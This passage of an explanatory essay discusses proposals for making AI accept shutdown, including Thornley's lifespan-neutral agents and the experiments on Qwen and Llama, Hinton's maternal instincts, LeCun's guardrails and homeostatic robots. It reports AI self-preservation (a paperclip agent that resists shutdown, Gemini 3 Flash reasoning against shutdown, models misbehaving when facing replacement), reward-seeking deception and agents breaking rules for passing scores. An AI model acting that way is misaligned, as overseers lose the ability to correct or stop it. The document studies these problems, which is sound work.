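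An agent can seldom be sure how long it will keep running. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can either let people shut it down or resist. Resisting loses it one paperclip but makes it much more likely to run for longer.

| | Chance of a short run | Paperclips in a short run | Chance of a long run | Paperclips in a long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 10% | 3 | 1.2 |
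| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 90% | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of run. If the run is short, allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0. If the run is long, it gets 3 instead of 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the agent allows it. The only advantage of resisting is a better chance of a long run, and the agent won't give up a paperclip for that because it has no preference between long and short runs.

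This kind of reasoning can go badly wrong for people. Suppose a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. You should probably pay, because paying makes it much less likely that someone will smash your windscreen, even though you would rather have kept the money whether it survives or not. Thornley answers that you care whether your windscreen survives, whereas the agent doesn't care whether its run is long. His argument works only if resisting shutdown leaves the agent worse off for a given length of run.

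The example agent's only goal is to make paperclips, and it still allows shutdown. Thornley intends the proposal for cases like this, where developers have failed to give an agent the goals they wanted. He expects it to be easier to train than good values, because the length of a run is easy to measure and doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

The training method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent goes through the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices. For collecting a coin, it receives

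reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The current run's position in the series is i, the number of times the agent has already chosen that length is a, and the number of lengths available is k. Cullen and colleagues set λ, a number between 0 and 1, at 0.9.

In the grid with the button, the coin worth 2 is the best available in a short run and the coin worth 4 is the best in a long one, so collecting either gives a c/m of 1. Suppose the agent chose the long run the first two times. A third long run earns 0.9¹, or 0.9, while a short one earns 0.9⁻¹, or about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember which length it has chosen more often, it does best by choosing each half the time and collecting the best coin either way.

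*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the method on simple agents. Cullen and colleagues then found that larger networks also varied the length of their runs on grids not used in training. For the run lengths they chose, these agents collected 11 to 18 percent more of the available coins than ordinary agents did.

The latest version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The probability that Qwen gave to the longer run fell from 99.5 percent before training to 48.7 percent afterwards.

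In a harder test, the models faced a kind of choice that was not in their training, like the one in the paperclip table. They could give up some of their score to make a longer run more likely, which always raised their expected score. Training reduced the average probability of making this trade from 62 to 30 percent in Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent in Llama. According to Thornley's theory it should be zero, so the training produced only part of the intended behaviour. Llama also became less likely to prolong its run when this would have improved its score for every length of run, which the theory does not require.

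All these tests used grids or written multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how an agent with real tools would respond to an order to stop. The researchers also acknowledge that the agent's lack of preference doesn't by itself stop it from creating other agents, which might resist shutdown.

Thorstad objects that neutrality about lifespan makes agents less useful. In the grid with the button, an agent that always takes the long run collects coins worth 4, while one that chooses at random averages 3. If the distant coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thornley argues that agents in the real world will seldom face such a choice, since almost anything they do leaves some chance of both a short run and a long one. But no experiment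 has measured how much useful work a neutral agent does overall.

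## Proposals to build in care for people or for the self

An agent that doesn't care how long it runs may not care about people either. If natural selection gave people their concern for themselves, it also gave them parental love and sympathy, so a designed mind would lack all three by default. Some researchers therefore want to build in care for people, and others want to make machines care about their own condition.

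### Why kindness isn't the default

In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky answers people who hope to make an AI kind by raising it as good parents raise a child. The title comes from a science fiction story in which a captain takes a control lever from the bridge of an alien ship to his own ship, which can then dematerialize too. Yudkowsky compares a loving upbringing to that lever. He argues that people credit the upbringing with the whole result because it is visible and varies from family to family, while the brain machinery that responds to it is hidden and much the same in everyone.

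Yudkowsky concludes that programmers would find it easier to write unconditional niceness than niceness that depends on good parents, because a conditional response needs more machinery. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather, for example, needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it must also detect the cold and connect that signal to its fur. Children who return kindness for kindness have likewise inherited a complicated conditional response. Upbringing affects only minds built to respond to it, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would still want only paperclips after a happy childhood. Nor would an AI grow resentful unless somebody built the machinery for that as well.

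*Sympathetic Minds* (2009) distinguishes sympathy from the ability to predict what others will do. Yudkowsky suggests that people predict one another partly by putting their own brains into a similar state, which he calls empathy. Sympathy makes us hurt when someone else hurts. It may have begun with mothers and siblings. A mother who winces when her child winces will help in many situations without a separate instinct for each. Selection could then have extended the same response to allies.

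An AI could predict what people will do without feeling anything for them, just as an engineer can predict when a bridge will fail. If it needed people's help to make paperclips, it might learn that they trust someone who smiles, and display a smile. Yudkowsky bases part of his account on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to doing something and to seeing it done. Scientists dispute how much these cells contribute to human sympathy, but his main point requires only that a mind can understand suffering without caring about it.

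Both essays describe programmers writing an AI's responses themselves. Language models learn their responses in training, and Tice and colleagues found that training models on documents about well-behaved AIs improved their answers even in situations the documents didn't cover. So something like an upbringing can work on a language model, perhaps because learning to predict human writing builds some of the machinery that Yudkowsky thought would be missing. It is less clear whether that machinery includes sympathy or only detailed knowledge of how sympathetic people behave.

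### Innate social drives

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more specific theory of what a machine would lack. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he describes the human brain as a reinforcement learner whose rewards come from dozens of innate drives, such as those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. Another drive, which he calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when someone who is paying attention to us is pleased, and bad when they are displeased. It also works when we only imagine their reaction. For example, Byrnes thinks someone saving up for a car enjoys saving right away because they take pride in the plan, even though they seem to be accepting an unpleasant present for a later reward.

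Ordinary rewards would not have this effect on a robot. Suppose its owner secretly presses a reward button whenever they notice it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to come to want to be seen following the rules, and to deceive people when that works better. Human rewards are different because they depend on our own thoughts, so we can feel ashamed of a plan nobody else knows about.

Byrnes expects powerful AI to come from reinforcement learning agents designed more like brains. These would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Language models, by contrast, learn by imitating people and show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces. He doesn't say whether that behaviour would survive in much more capable models. His pessimism is therefore mostly about a kind of system that nobody has built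 yet.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what might happen if programmers copied these drives. Byrnes would leave out the ones that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. (Hinton has also traced some unattractive traits to evolution, including tribalism and loyalty to strong leaders, according to Fortune (2026).) Even sympathy could be dangerous by itself, because an AI that wanted only for people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Byrnes hopes that a drive for approval would counteract this by making the AI respect what people want.

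Byrnes discusses three ways in which the combination could fail. The AI might sympathise with the wrong things, caring as little about people as we do about bacteria, or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its desires to bring about particular results might eventually crowd out its wish to be honest and helpful, although Byrnes thinks it needs both kinds of desire. Its good behaviour might also depend on a balance of power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligent AI might know that nobody could catch it. But some people ask themselves what Jesus or a favourite cartoon character would think of them, and they don't try to brainwash the character. Byrnes presents the arguments about power as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, and he spent a long time unsure which was right.

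### Hinton's mothers

Hinton proposed a similar addition in August 2025 at a conference in Las Vegas. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports Hinton's prediction that any smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* adds that Hinton doesn't think people can keep such machines subservient forever. He therefore wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

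A baby controls its mother through her own motives. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution made mothers unable to bear the sound of their babies crying. An AI with a comparable motive might still want to survive and gain power, but it would use both to look after us. In another interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI design*, he said we would like such beings to care about us more than about themselves, but he doesn't think they do now. In September 2026, he said that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

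Hinton argued in Las Vegas that most caring AIs would not want to get rid of the maternal instinct, because they would not want us to die. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it, because she can foresee what might happen to the child. Hinton's argument puts Bostrom's point about agents protecting their goals to a more hopeful use, since the tendency that would make a bad goal hard to correct would also help to preserve a good one. But EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he later questioned, in October 2026, whether developers could create a protective disposition that would last in a system able to rewrite its own code.

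According to Entrepreneur, he acknowledged when he made the proposal that he had no method for creating one. Real maternal care is also less suitable as a model than it sounds. Trivers's theory predicts that mothers will limit what they give each child and favour their own children over other people's. A baby's crying may get its mother up at night, but she decides whether to vaccinate it. An AI that cared for us in this way might overrule us for our own good.

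An AI built to care for people might also refuse to let us switch it off. A mother with a small baby has a stronger reason than most people to stay alive, even if she gives no weight to her own welfare. In Potter and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its partner would suffer if it shut down. An AI that believed people needed it could reason the same way and resist shutdown for their sake.

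A column in TechCentral.ie calls Hinton's proposal sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. His argument doesn't need this assumption, since fathers and adoptive parents also become devoted to children they look after. The column also quotes his remark that we want AI mothers instead of AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". That difference is a good reason to prefer assistants for anyone who wants AI to accept shutdown.

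Other people hope that AI will love us as its parents. *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but the young care for their parents in only a few species. So Hinton chose the more common kind of love to imitate, though neither kind would appear in a machine just because people made it. The philosopher Michael Prinzing proposed instructing a superintelligent AI to love humanity, partly because it could fulfil most other goals in ways nobody intended. An instruction to love is harder to satisfy with a trick, but the AI would still need the right idea of what love requires.

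### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun responded that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own "objective-driven AI", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. In LeCun's design, the system can only pursue objectives that people give it, within built-in guardrails. The two most important guardrails are submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over, a rule that Yudkowsky's traffic controller lacked. LeCun compares these guardrails to the instincts of animals and people. But the two proposals differ more than he suggests, because Hinton expects submission to fail.

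A passage quoted in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment* shows how such instincts might work. The agent has a module that calculates a cost, and the agent chooses actions that it expects to keep this cost low over the long run. Designers could motivate empathy by making the cost fall when the agent perceives joy in nearby humans.

But an agent can perceive joy without making people's lives go well. If the cost fell by 1 for every smiling face the agent detected, it could lower the cost more by hanging up photographs than by helping a grieving widow. Designers could add a rule against photographs, but they would then have to anticipate the next shortcut. The two main guardrails can also conflict, for example when an owner orders the agent to do something that would make a stranger miserable. Someone has to decide in advance which should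 take priority, or how much weight each should have.

LeCun's list of possible drives also includes feeling good when the energy supply is full, a counterpart of hunger. A robot with this drive would want to keep its battery charged for its own sake, not only to finish its work. This would be a small degree of self-concern, though far short of a fear of death. LeCun has argued that machines lack survival instincts because they did not evolve, but this example shows how easily a designer could add part of such an instinct for practical reasons.

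### Relatedness by task

Engineers can make machines help one another without giving them instincts. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote Hamilton's rule into the controllers of simulated robots to decide when one robot should accept a loss or a risk for the good of its team.

They replaced reproductive success with productivity, meaning progress towards a goal. In their simplest example, each robot has to reach a point on a flat surface. Its productivity is the remaining distance multiplied by its speed towards the goal. A robot 3 metres west of its goal and moving at 1 metre per second scores 3 if it heads east, 0 if it heads north and −3 if it heads west.

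Relatedness depends on the importance of the robots' tasks. If w stands for importance, robot i's relatedness to robot j is

r = wⱼ / wᵢ

Suppose robot A has a task of importance 1 and robot B has one of importance 4. A's relatedness to B is 4, and B's relatedness to A is 1/4. If a detour would set A back 2 units of progress and gain B 1 unit, B's gain multiplied by A's relatedness to B is 4, which exceeds A's loss of 2, so A gives way. If B could make the same detour for A, A's gain multiplied by B's relatedness to A would be only 0.25, so B would carry on.

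In biology, relatedness doesn't exceed 1, so selection never favours giving up more offspring than the relative gains. A robot with a minor task, however, can have a relatedness in the thousands. This makes sense because multiplying both sides of the rule by wᵢ shows that the robot should help when wⱼB is at least wᵢC, which means that helping doesn't reduce the team's total progress, weighted by importance. Butler and Egerstedt proved that if every robot follows the rule, and any two robots that affect each other do so in both directions, the group as a whole makes weighted progress towards its goals.

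They first tried the rule on two robots that had to swap places while keeping their distance from each other. Without the rule, the robots would get stuck face to face. With it, both moved aside when their tasks were equally important. When the blue robot's task was less important, it backed away from its own goal and took the longer detour. In a simulation with eight robots, the researchers gave one task an importance of a million, another a thousand and the rest 1. The other robots moved out of the way of the one with the most important task, even when this took them further from their own goals.

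These robots have no concern for kin or for themselves. How readily a robot gives way depends only on the importance of its task, a number its designers can change. Waibel's robots evolved to share because their groupmates were usually clones, whereas Butler and Egerstedt's help whichever robot has the more important task. So engineers can use the mathematics of kin selection without reproducing family loyalty. In the simulations, robots took detours but never had to sacrifice themselves, and the controllers considered only the immediate effects of each move. People also have to set the importance of each task, which is much easier for robots crossing a room than for an AI deciding between one person's welfare and another's.

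### Machines with bodily needs

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio propose building robots whose own condition is at risk. Living bodies have to keep their temperature, energy and chemistry within certain limits, a process called homeostasis. Damasio has long argued that feelings evolved as a way for animals to sense how well their bodies are doing this. Man and Damasio think that machines are indifferent to what they do partly because nothing that happens to them matters to their own condition.

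Man and Damasio's robot would have a soft, sensor-filled body that pressure, heat or tearing could damage. It would learn to associate sights and sounds with changes inside its body and act to keep its condition within safe limits. They suggest that such a robot might develop something equivalent to feelings, which would give it its own way of judging whether a situation was good or bad. To make it treat others well, they would link its feelings to those it perceives in others, so that somebody else's pain would be bad for it too.

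In 2022, Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a much simpler version of the idea in *Need is all you need*. They trained neural networks to classify pictures of digits and clothes, and made how fast each network learned depend on the objects it classified. A network that recognised the objects correctly could keep itself learning well. These networks adapted better than ordinary ones when the correct labels kept changing, especially when the changes were rapid. This is evidence that vulnerability can help a machine learn, but a variable learning rate is very different from a body that can feel pain.

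The proposal would deliberately give machines the self-concern that Yudkowsky and Boudry are glad they lack. The coffee robot protects itself only while it has coffee to deliver, but a robot that values its own condition always has a reason to resist shutdown. Linking its feelings to people's feelings might restrain it, as sympathy restrains most of us, but most of us still would not let someone kill us for their convenience.

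Followers of Jonas might doubt that sensors and a soft skin are enough to produce real needs. But if the proposal did work, it would create beings that could suffer. In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so, because people could cause enormous suffering before they understood what they had made.

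### What developers ask of their models

Developers of language models now publish documents that describe the character they want, including how a model should regard its shutdown. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to get its way. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to put this restraint above even its broader ethical judgment, because training could have left that judgment mistaken without anyone noticing.

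The constitution encourages Claude to think afresh about memory and continuity, without assuming that they mean for it what they mean for a person. It doesn't tell Claude that it has no self to care about. It also says that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to value obedience for its own sake. Anthropic worries that a model trained only to conform would have no other values to guide it if it ever stopped conforming. The constitution adds that people have long experience of humanlike minds and hardly any of minds without values of their own. This is a reason not to treat the argument about designed minds as a plan for building them. Even if engineers could make a mind that cared only about its instructions, they might be less able to predict its behavior than that of a more humanlike mind.

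Anthropic has also promised to keep the parameters of the models it releases for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. One of its reasons was that some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. In the coffee problem, the promise raises s, the value of being off, by making retirement less final. It can do this only if the model values its own continuation and believes the promise.

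Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is more straightforward. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The last requirement addresses the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which broke the rules to get a passing score. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027. Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and training may or may not produce that behaviour.

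### Is it wrong to make a willing servant?

If developers succeed, they may create minds that serve people gladly and don't care whether they are switched off. This raises no ethical problem if the minds have no more inner life than a chess program. Philosophers disagree about what would follow if a designed mind were a person, with experiences and interests that matter as much as ours.

Steve Petersen defends designed servants in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007). He argues that slavery is wrong largely because it forces people to live against their own wishes, whereas a robot built to love doing laundry would be doing what it most wanted to do. It would have no secret longing for freedom to suppress, just as Yudkowsky's unselfish AI has no self-interest to suppress. We didn't choose the desires that evolution and upbringing gave us, and we don't think this makes our favourite activities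 a form of slavery.

Critics object that the same argument would permit people to engineer human babies who longed to be servants. Petersen replies that few ethical theories can easily explain why even this would be wrong, and that the explanations they do offer don't carry over to robots. Engineering an embryo, for example, might deprive a child of the life it would otherwise have led, but the laundry robot would not have existed without the design.

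Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that if an AI deserves the same moral consideration as a human being, its makers should design it to appreciate its own worth and leave it free to examine and revise its values. They imagine a conscious space probe designed to dive happily into the sun to collect some data. If the probe's life matters as much as a person's, they say, its makers have given it a false idea of its own importance by designing it to sacrifice that life for a minor result, even if it does so happily.

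Petersen's argument answers the objection that a willing servant must be frustrated, but not this one. A person can be content and still be mistaken about what others owe them, as some people raised under a caste system have been. Schwitzgebel and Garza could still allow some sacrifices, since a probe that understood its own value might choose to dive into the sun to save a city.

Self-respect in this sense doesn't require self-concern. A mind could recognise that its welfare counts as much as anyone else's without giving it any extra weight, like the unselfish inhabitants of Crisp's imaginary planet. Designers could therefore leave out the special preference for oneself that selection favoured without building a mind that thinks it is worthless.

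Such a mind would not always accept shutdown, though. If it judged that its life was worth more than the convenience of switching it off, respect for its own value would give it a reason to object. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel accepts this consequence and argues that people should not make AI persons who will always put human interests first, even if those persons would be happy. Hinton wants beings that care more about us than about themselves, but Schwitzgebel opposes creating such beings if they are persons. Developers could avoid this conflict by not building AI persons at all, but they would need to know which designs would produce one, and there is no agreed test for that.
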